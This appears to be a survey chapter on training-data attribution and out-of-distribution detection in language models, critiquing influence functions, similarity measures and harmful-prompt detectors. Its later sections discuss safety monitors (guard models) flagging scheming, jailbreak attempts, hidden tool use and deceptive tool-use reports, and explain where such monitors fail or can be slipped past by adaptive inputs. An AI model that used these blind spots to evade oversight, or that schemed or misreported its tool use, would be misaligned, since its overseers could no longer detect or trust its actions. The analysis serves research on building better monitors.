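Measuring the influence of every example directly would take one training run per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate it from a single trained network:

rise in test loss if example i is removed ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

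Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i, meaning the rate at which that loss changes with each weight, and g_test is the same gradient for the test input. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Removing example i removes g_i from the total gradient. Multiplying g_i by H⁻¹ gives the resulting change in the weights, and multiplying that change by g_test gives the change in the test loss.

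The formula assumes that the change is small. In the example above, with a test target of 1, its estimate is within 2% of the true value when there are 100 copies. With a single copy, it gives 0.125, while the true rise in loss is 0.375. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where H has an inverse, which is rarely true of a deep network. In practice, researchers add a constant to the diagonal of H (damping) and approximate the inverse.

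Unlike representations, gradients depend on the labels. For a network's last layer, the dot product of two gradients is

g·g′ = [(p − y)·(p′ − y′)] × (h·h′)

where h is the penultimate representation, p the list of predicted probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Similarity between representations is therefore only one of two factors. Suppose a network with two classes sees two nearly identical cats, one of which someone has mislabelled "dog", and gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 for both. The mislabelled photograph's gradient is 999 times as large as the other's and points the opposite way, although the representations are almost the same.

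### Tests of plausibility

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 ways of choosing the most relevant training example, using two datasets each of images, text and tables. They set three minimal requirements. First, the ranking of training examples should change when an untrained network replaces the trained one. Second, the top example should belong to the class that the network predicts. Third, after they merged each dataset's classes at random into two and trained a network on the merged labels, the top example should come from the same original class as the test input.

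| Measure | Depends on training | Same predicted class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | not always | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Influence functions did badly because a few training examples had extremely large gradients. These examples ranked highest for many test inputs, whatever the inputs' class, much as hubs do in a neighbour search. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring the gradients' lengths.

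Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients. This measure scored 0.996 partly because it uses the labels. The part that compares prediction errors can be negative only when two examples have different labels. That doesn't explain the measure's lead on original classes, where comparing prediction errors alone did no better than chance.

The two class tests measure whether an explanation would seem sensible to a user, not whether the example influenced the prediction. An influential example may well belong to another class, as the mislabelled cat does, and would then fail these tests. Plausible explanations may also give users unwarranted confidence. Hanawa and colleagues cite a report that users had more confidence in predictions explained with similar examples than in those explained with contributing features.

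### Hidden states in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared influence functions with the similarity of hidden states, the usual name for representations in a language model. They fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion weights each on small datasets that contained known categories of examples. Then they checked whether each method's top training example belonged to the same category as the test example. For Llama 2, the results included:

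| Category to match | Hidden-state similarity | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (20 of 250 examples) | 97.7% | 7.3% |
| Emotion expressed in a sentence | 88.5% | 33.2% |
| Type of grammatical change | 100% | 39.0% |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 100% | 99.0% |
| Phrase that triggers harmful answers (five phrases) | 100% | 42.6% |

These figures show that hidden states are very good at finding examples of the same kind. Li and colleagues assumed that those examples were the most influential and scored the methods accordingly, so the figures don't show that they were. The assumption is reasonable for the harmful examples as a group. After fine-tuning on them, Llama 2 answered about 91% of harmful requests, up from 0.24%, while benign examples had almost no effect. But this doesn't show that the closest harmful example mattered more than the other 19.

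Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples each method selected. The examples selected by hidden-state similarity gave the best results on emotions and grammar. On arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well. This is better evidence, but while it shows that the selected examples are useful for training, it doesn't establish that the original model would have behaved differently without them.

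There are three proposed reasons for the influence functions' poor results. With damping, the approximate inverse of H is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the methods do little more than compare gradients. It is also hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The third reason is that changes in weights may not reflect changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's weights by a distance of 0.13 but had completely different effects on its safety. However, an influence function also uses the direction of the change, through g_test, which weakens this last argument.

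### Comparing scores with actual retraining

Similarity between hidden states performs much worse when tested against actual retraining. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model separately on each of 100 random subsets of each dataset. For every test example, they ranked the subsets by the model's resulting loss and by each method's scores, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Similarity between last-layer hidden states had an average correlation of 0.039, compared with 0.185 for the best gradient-based method.

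AirRep trains a representation to predict how training data affects a model's loss. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 500 million weights on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on held-out examples. They then trained an encoder, starting from the text-embedding model GTE-Small, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss. This raised the average correlation from 0.077 to 0.198. Giving more weight to the most relevant examples in each subset raised it to 0.262.

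Sun and colleagues also tested whether each method's top example had the same category as the test example. The two standards can disagree considerably:

| Method | FLAN: same task | FLAN: correlation with retraining | SafeRLHF: same safety label | SafeRLHF: correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 50.6% | 0.009 | 90.6% | 0.268 |
| LoGra (gradients) | 85.4% | 0.198 | 83.2% | 0.268 |
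| AirRep | 86.4% | 0.211 | 87.2% | 0.461 |

On FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks, GTE-Small found an example of the right task about half the time, but its scores were almost no help in predicting the effects of retraining. On SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe answers, it was the best at matching safety labels but far worse than AirRep at predicting those effects.

The retraining test isn't a perfect measure of a single neighbour's influence either. It scores whole subsets, so a method could identify the few most important examples and still do badly because of noise in its scores for the rest. Even AirRep's correlation is modest, though randomness in training would prevent any method from reaching 1. AirRep also requires a lot of initial computation. Including this, it uses less computation than a gradient-based method with similar storage needs only after about 475,000 examples.

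*STRIDE* (2026) also fits its scores to the results of retraining on subsets of the training data, but it models how the data change a network's activations. It argues that methods based on similarity alone lack this causal grounding.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) describes a control for models that learn from artificial tables of data, where researchers know which mechanisms generated each table. The control compares removing the highest-scoring tables that share a mechanism with removing the same number of random tables that share it. If both removals have the same effect, the scores have identified a relevant category but not its most influential members. The same control would work for the harmful requests: researchers could remove either the five closest or five others chosen at random and compare the effects.

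### Agreement between methods

If several methods measured influence well, they should largely agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. Each method uses gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words.

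Methods within a family generally represented the training documents in similar ways, but their rankings of those documents agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little on either the representations or the rankings, and this pattern was stable across models. For example, the rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated, so they can't both be accurate measures of influence. Agreement wouldn't prove that two methods were right, and Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to find out which method was closest to the truth.

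Among the individual neighbours examined, those chosen by word overlap often shared a repeated prompt template. Gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends. The topics differ, but both kinds of response are about what the model can't or won't do.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only when word overlap was paired with embeddings. They argue that two methods can agree on which document ranks higher even when their full rankings barely correlate, as happened with plain gradients and influence functions. But they fitted a separate prediction rule for each test input,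 and that rule could reverse the order, so even exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable. High accuracy with almost no average correlation therefore suggests that the two methods agreed on some inputs and gave opposite rankings on others.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that when agreement between methods is low, someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the training data.

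### Reporting similarity without a causal claim

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) hold that similar training text is worth showing as long as nobody presents it as a cause. Their model, Steerling-8B, can retrieve the closest matches to its output from about 11 billion training passages. They call this "representational provenance" and state that they make no claim about influence, which would take too much computation to estimate at that scale.

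A retrieved passage can help someone check a fact or find a source, even if the model would have written the same thing without training on it. If the training data contain a hundred copies of the passage, it is hard to show that any one copy influenced the output, but it is still true that the data contain similar text.

The claim that the examples are similar still has to be accurate. Madsen and colleagues say that retrieval is meaningful if the scores reflect the model's own representations, which is guaranteed when the same encoder is used for prediction and retrieval. Steerling's search instead uses stored vectors from a different embedding model, and a small trained network converts Steerling's representations into that model's space. In a test of this search, 96.8% of queries found their own source passage among the top ten results. But those queries came from the stored passages,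 so the test measured the accuracy of the search, not of the conversion. The search results may therefore partly reflect similarity in the embedding model's representations rather than in Steerling's.

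## Comparing inputs inside language models

Madsen and colleagues could search Steerling's training text because they had built the model. Most people who want to compare an input with a language model's training data can't search that data. Developers often keep it secret, and Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that even an available corpus is usually too large for computing something as simple as the average representation. It is also hard to define what counts as out of distribution. A corpus collected from the web covers many languages and includes recipes, court rulings and computer code, so few ordinary prompts are clearly outside it.

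Language models also have a large number of classes. They learn to predict the next token, so each token in the vocabulary is in effect a class, and Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them. These classes don't group texts by meaning, since "The capital of France is" and "Last spring she moved to" can both continue with "Paris".

Finally, a language model produces a vector for each token at every layer, rather than one for the whole input. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of 20 tokens has 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers.

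### Choosing a reference set

Researchers usually compare a new input with a reference set they choose, such as 40,000 harmless prompts, instead of with the training corpus. An input can differ greatly from this set even if the model was trained on millions of similar texts. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) rely on this distinction in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their tests include flattery and insecure code, which certainly appear in pretraining data, but they trained their own safety classifiers on data that excluded these failures.

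The right reference set depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) addresses how to decide whether a request falls within the job of a particular AI agent. A question about mortgages may be ordinary for the underlying model but out of scope for an agent that books flights.

*Text-ADBench* (2025), which compares anomaly detectors on text, found that embedding quality strongly affected the results. Deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as k-nearest neighbours. The choice of layer and the method of combining tokens may therefore matter more than the distance formula.

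### What changes with depth

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) followed the last token's vector through five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion weights. They used 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus, and estimated the intrinsic dimension with an extension of TwoNN that can also use more distant neighbours.

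In four of the models, the estimate began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. The peak disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the corpus, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys grammar and meaning. Untrained models had no peak either. Near the peak, sequences had quite different neighbours than at the first layer, and probes for grammar and meaning started to work fairly well.

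In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found a similar early peak in image and protein models and, in a preliminary test, in one language model. They located the semantic content in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it first appears during the peak.

This rise could be real even though Schulte and Rügamer proved that layers can't increase the intrinsic dimension. The last token's vector takes in information from the other tokens at every layer, so its intrinsic dimension can grow even if that of the whole sequence can't. The rise could also be an artifact of biased estimates, which Schulte and Rügamer warn about.

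#### Why middle layers often work better

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's output as a text embedding on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering or reranking texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers by test score slightly favours the middle layers, but this is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. The results agree with Odonnat and colleagues' probes of language models.

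The last layer has to produce the right logits for the next token. Two sentences that continue with "Paris" therefore need similar final vectors, even if their subjects differ. Two descriptions of the same event need different final vectors if one stops before a name and the other before a verb. In the middle layers, the model has already combined information from the whole text but doesn't yet have to turn it into a prediction. Skean and colleagues describe these layers as balancing keeping useful information and discarding low-level noise.

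They also measured how widely a prompt's token vectors spread out:

entropy = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives roughly the number of directions in use. Four equally long vectors at right angles give 4, and four identical vectors give 1. In models that predict the next token, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. It changed less in BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

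This drop is compatible with the peak in intrinsic dimension because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. Skean and colleagues measured entropy across the tokens within one prompt, while Cheng and colleagues measured dimension across the last tokens of different prompts. If each prompt's tokens lay along one line, but the line was different for every prompt, the entropy would be low and the dimension across prompts could still be high.

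#### Can language models collapse?

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) extends the study of neural collapse to language models. Full collapse is impossible in a model like Llama-3-8B if each token counts as a class, because all 128,000 class means would have to be equally far apart, and at most 4,097 points can be equally far apart in 4,096 dimensions. The same text can also have several correct continuations. "The weather today is" might precede "sunny" in one document and "cold" in another, and its single vector can't equal both class means.

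Partial collapse is still possible, but it would group texts by their next token. This grouping would help the model's predictions without making the last layer better for finding texts about the same subject.

### One vector from many tokens

The simplest choice is to represent an input by its last token's vector. In a next-token model, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole input. But the model also has to use that token's final-layer vector to predict the next token. In the earliest layers, the last token's vector may reflect little more than the last word, so texts ending in "the" could be neighbours regardless of topic.

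Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on a single position. Shaheen and Mendelson found this more stable than using the last token for their method. However, averaging can hide a few unusual tokens in a long text.

Suppose that, along one direction, ordinary tokens vary independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1. Replacing one of them with a token 10 standard deviations above the mean raises the average by only about 0.1. Detecting such prompts from their averages gives an AUROC of 0.76, which falls to 0.59 with 1,000 tokens per prompt.

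Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replace the average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others:

pooled vector = Σ_s a_s z_s, where a_s = e^(β w·z_s) / Σ_t e^(β w·z_t)

Here z_s is the vector of token s, w is a query vector that determines which tokens get more weight, and β controls how strongly w affects the weights. If β is 0, every token has the same weight and the result is the ordinary average. If β is 1 and w has length 1 and points along the direction in the example, the odd token gets about 99% of the weight in the 100-token prompt. The pooled value is then about 9.9, compared with about 1 for an ordinary prompt. A query pointing the opposite way would give the odd token almost no weight, so the method depends on having suitable queries.

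Averaging can also hide the difference completely. In Hofmann and colleagues' example, each text has two tokens with two coordinates. With a query of (1, 1) and β set to 1, the results are:

| Text | Tokens | Average | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.96, 0.96) |
| Unfamiliar | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The method, AP-OOD, learns several queries from the reference texts. For each query, it pools the tokens of a new text, pools all the reference tokens in the same way, and measures the difference between the two results along the query. The score is the sum of the squared differences. Training chooses queries that keep this score low for reference texts, with an extra term that stops the queries from shrinking to zero. When β is 0 and there are as many queries as dimensions, the score reduces to the squared Mahalanobis distance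 of the average.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. Such models can fail strangely on other publishers' articles; other researchers had found that one often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". When the methods used the input's token vectors, their average FPR95 over four collections of unfamiliar texts was 4.7% for AP-OOD, 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 60.6% for the k-th-neighbour distance. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, FPR95 was 12.9% for AP-OOD and 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance. For English–French translation, however, AP-OOD lowered the average only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so better pooling doesn't always solve the problem.

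### Turning OOD scores into hallucination detectors

Liu and colleagues instead use OOD scores to detect wrong answers. They treat generating each token as a classification among all tokens in the vocabulary, compute a score for each step from the last layer's vector, and average the scores over the answer.

One score measures how far the vector is from the point where the model would prefer a different token. For the top token a and an alternative b, the distance is

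distance = (logit of a − logit of b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where w_a and w_b are the output layer's weights for the two tokens. If the logits are 12 and 9 and the weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the vector would have to move 2 units before b overtook a. The method divides this distance by how far the vector lies from the average training vector, then averages the result over many alternatives.

Another score measures how well the vector lines up with the weights of the top token, and it also requires the average training vector. Liu and colleagues couldn't compute that average, so they used the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. The output layer of Llama 3.2 has no offsets, so this point is zero, and the score reduces to the top logit divided by the length of the vector.

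They compared the scores on multiple-choice questions about common sense, using a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The baseline was perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words low probabilities:

| Score | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 |
| Alignment, average taken from the task's training questions | 0.628 |
| Alignment, average set to zero | 0.661 |
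| Distance to other tokens, whole vocabulary | 0.682 |
| Distance to other tokens, 1,000 likeliest | 0.692 |

The gains over perplexity are modest, and the 1,000 alternatives were chosen by their score on the same questions. More importantly, neither score compares the answer with any stored examples. Both measure how strongly the model predicts one token over others, which is closer to softmax confidence than to familiarity. A model that has learned a common misconception may strongly predict the wrong answer.

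### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) uses stored examples for tasks where a language model chooses between labels, such as judging whether an answer is correct. The method adapts the idea behind DkNN's credibility but also accounts for the distance to the neighbours.

A small network called an adaptor first converts the language model's last hidden vector into a shorter one and computes new logits from it. The method then needs three quantities.

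Similarity, q, is the number of training examples, counted from the nearest, that support the prediction before the first one that doesn't. An example supports the prediction if it has the predicted label and the model classified it correctly. If the three nearest examples support the prediction and the fourth doesn't, q is 3, even if later examples support it.

To compute Distance, d, the method first measures how far the input is from its nearest training example. For each class, it then finds the share of held-out calibration examples that are farther than this from their own nearest training example. The smallest of these shares is d, so d is 0 if the input is farther out than every calibration example of some class.

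Magnitude is the logit z of the predicted label, as in an ordinary classifier. The three are combined as follows:

p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

This is a softmax with a variable base. An ordinary softmax uses e, about 2.72, and has no d. For two labels with logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the first label changes like this:

| Situation | q | d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
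| Ordinary softmax | – | – | 0.88 |
| Many supporting neighbours, ordinary distance | 50 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| A few supporting neighbours, ordinary distance | 3 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Nearest example does not support the prediction | 0 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Many supporting neighbours, unusually far away | 50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Farther away than all calibration examples | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

DkNN and CONFIDE could give high credibility to the inputs in the last two rows. Here the logits can't produce a confident answer unless the input is also reasonably close to the training data.

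Training starts with an ordinary softmax. After each pass through the data, the program recomputes q and d for every training example, leaving that example out of the comparison, and uses them in the loss for the next pass. Schmaltz then adds a separate calibration step, because the formula's output isn't yet a reliable probability that the prediction is correct.

With this formula, a single mislabelled training example can reduce q from 50 to 0 if it is the nearest one, and duplicates can inflate q. Since d works like a p-value, roughly a tenth or more of ordinary inputs will have a d of 0.1 or less and so get a rather uncertain answer. The method also can't detect an unfamiliar input if the adaptor or the language model has dropped the features that distinguish it.

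### Distance from typical safe prompts

Schmaltz's method needs labelled examples of every class. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) try to detect harmful prompts using only examples of safe ones. Their reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions. They embed each prompt with three separate text encoders instead of using the layers of the language model they want to protect.

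For each encoder, the method draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest reference prompt. It records whether any of these balls contain a new prompt, and how many do. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach the k-th nearest of the other new prompts, and records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and how many. This gives twelve numbers per prompt, and a model fitted to these numbers for safe prompts scores how unusual a new prompt's numbers are. A prompt's score can therefore depend on which other prompts are tested with it.

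The results for one version of the method vary widely. The last column gives the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones, which reverses the definition of FPR95 used for images:

| Source of harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
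| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement over the best rival, a safety classifier that flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. But their results show that Perspective API, a commercial service, flagged only 51.7% of safe prompts on OffensEval. On Civil Comments it flagged 14.1%, slightly fewer than their method did.

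A larger problem is that the harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones always came from held-out parts of the instruction collections. The scores may therefore reflect differences in source rather than harmfulness. A detector that recognised only tweets would score perfectly on OffensEval, even if it couldn't identify offensive language. The low scores on XSTest fit this explanation, since its prompts look more like ordinary requests. AdvBench doesn't fit it as well, because its prompts are also instructions. Using harmless tweets as the safe examples would test the explanation directly.

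The same problem affects the results for other languages. The detector's AUROC was about 0.98 on toxic texts in 14 languages, although its reference set was in English. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language. But the safe examples were English prompts, so the detector might have been reacting partly to the language.

The method failed when both kinds of text came from the same source. Its AUROC was about 0.5 on pairs of better and worse chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. This test was flawed too, because many of the supposedly safe responses contained toxic text and the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical.

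The method detected harmful requests rewritten as innocent-looking study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. Showing that it detected the harm and not the unusual phrasing would require testing it on harmless study questions written in the same way.

### Combining distance with a safety classifier

Feng and colleagues tested what happens to harmless but unfamiliar texts. Their benchmark, MOOD, covers seven kinds of bad behaviour. They fitted a Gaussian to the last-layer representations that their safety classifier, or guard model, produced for safe training conversations. The combined score is

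guard score + λ · Mahalanobis distance

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no unfamiliar examples. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, the shares flagged were:

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to bypass safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% |
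| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The distance helped with every kind of failure, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. It measures unfamiliarity, and harm is only one reason a conversation might be unfamiliar. Also adding perplexity raised the average slightly, to 45.7%. Perplexity worked poorly when only a few tokens were strange, as in deceptive reports about tool use, because it too is an average over the whole conversation.

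Feng and colleagues plotted the representations of a larger guard model to see why the distance helped more in some cases. Ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Flattering answers also lay near this line, so their distance added little, while insecure code lay farther away. The researchers suggest that the guard model had merged kinds of input that its training didn't require it to distinguish, much as the image classifier placed dogs among the cats.

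Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. Such a small addition can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides the squared distance along a direction by the reference data's variance in that direction. Suppose 20 out of 40,000 reference texts lie at a distance δ along a new direction. They add about 0.0005·δ² to the variance in that direction, so another text at the same distance contributes at most δ²/(0.0005·δ²) = 2,000 to the squared score, however large δ is.

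The average detection rate for the seven failures stayed at 44.8%, but those tests don't show whether the adjusted detector would flag unsafe conversations in Swahili. The adjustment makes every text in that direction look more ordinary, whatever its content.

### Separating meaning from topic, length and style

A detector's score alone doesn't show which feature the detector responds to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues investigated what probes learn when they are trained to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's representations. The probes did poorly on prompts from new sources, and controlled experiments showed that they had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. A distance score uses similar representations without labels to indicate which features matter, so it could easily have the same problem.

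*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes tests on models with two modes of behaviour, associated with the names Alice and Bob. The detector learns the distribution of internal features from trusted prompts and then has to identify the other mode. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in its *mad research update* that the detector can do this perfectly using only the name in the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced each name with a varied set of names and kept the Alice-like names in the test data out of the trusted data. This made detection harder on some datasets.

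In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, two more elaborate detectors, which first transform the activations, performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The update also warns that models might develop important anomalous behaviour that none of these methods reliably detects.

A simple control for length is to test how well a detector performs using length alone. Feng and colleagues checked that neither the length nor the complexity of the texts would trivially identify the failures in MOOD. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark of 17,180 labelled actions by groups of AI agents, includes token counts among the input features for some detectors. Running a detector on the counts alone would show how much they contribute.

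Style is easier to control when the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from one dataset and differ only in topic. Shaheen and Mendelson tested this case and a simpler one, in which the familiar texts were online newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar texts were film reviews and other kinds of writing. Their method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's vector with a few active features out of thousands. It keeps the ten strongest features at each layer, counts how often each feature follows another from one layer to the next in the reference texts, and gives high scores to texts with rare transitions.

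In an early test with a simpler score, using pairs of features in neighbouring layers gave an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.845 for using features one layer at a time, so the order of features across layers added useful information. Texts from the same domain shared the most features in the middle layers, which is consistent with Skean and colleagues' results.

Topics within one dataset were much harder to separate than different kinds of text. The smaller model did especially badly on CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 narrow purposes, probably because many of these purposes activate the same features. These tests control for style, but they only measure how well the detector recognises topics, so they don't establish whether it would recognise harm.

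Testing whether a detector responds to harm requires varying style and harmfulness separately. A detector fitted to safe instructions should be tested on safe instructions, harmful instructions, safe tweets and harmful tweets. If it gives high scores to both kinds of tweets and low scores to both kinds of instructions, it is detecting the style of tweets, not harm. Even a detector that passes this test can fail against people who keep adjusting an input until it gets through. This is one reason *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares whole batches of prompts with a reference set free of attacks.
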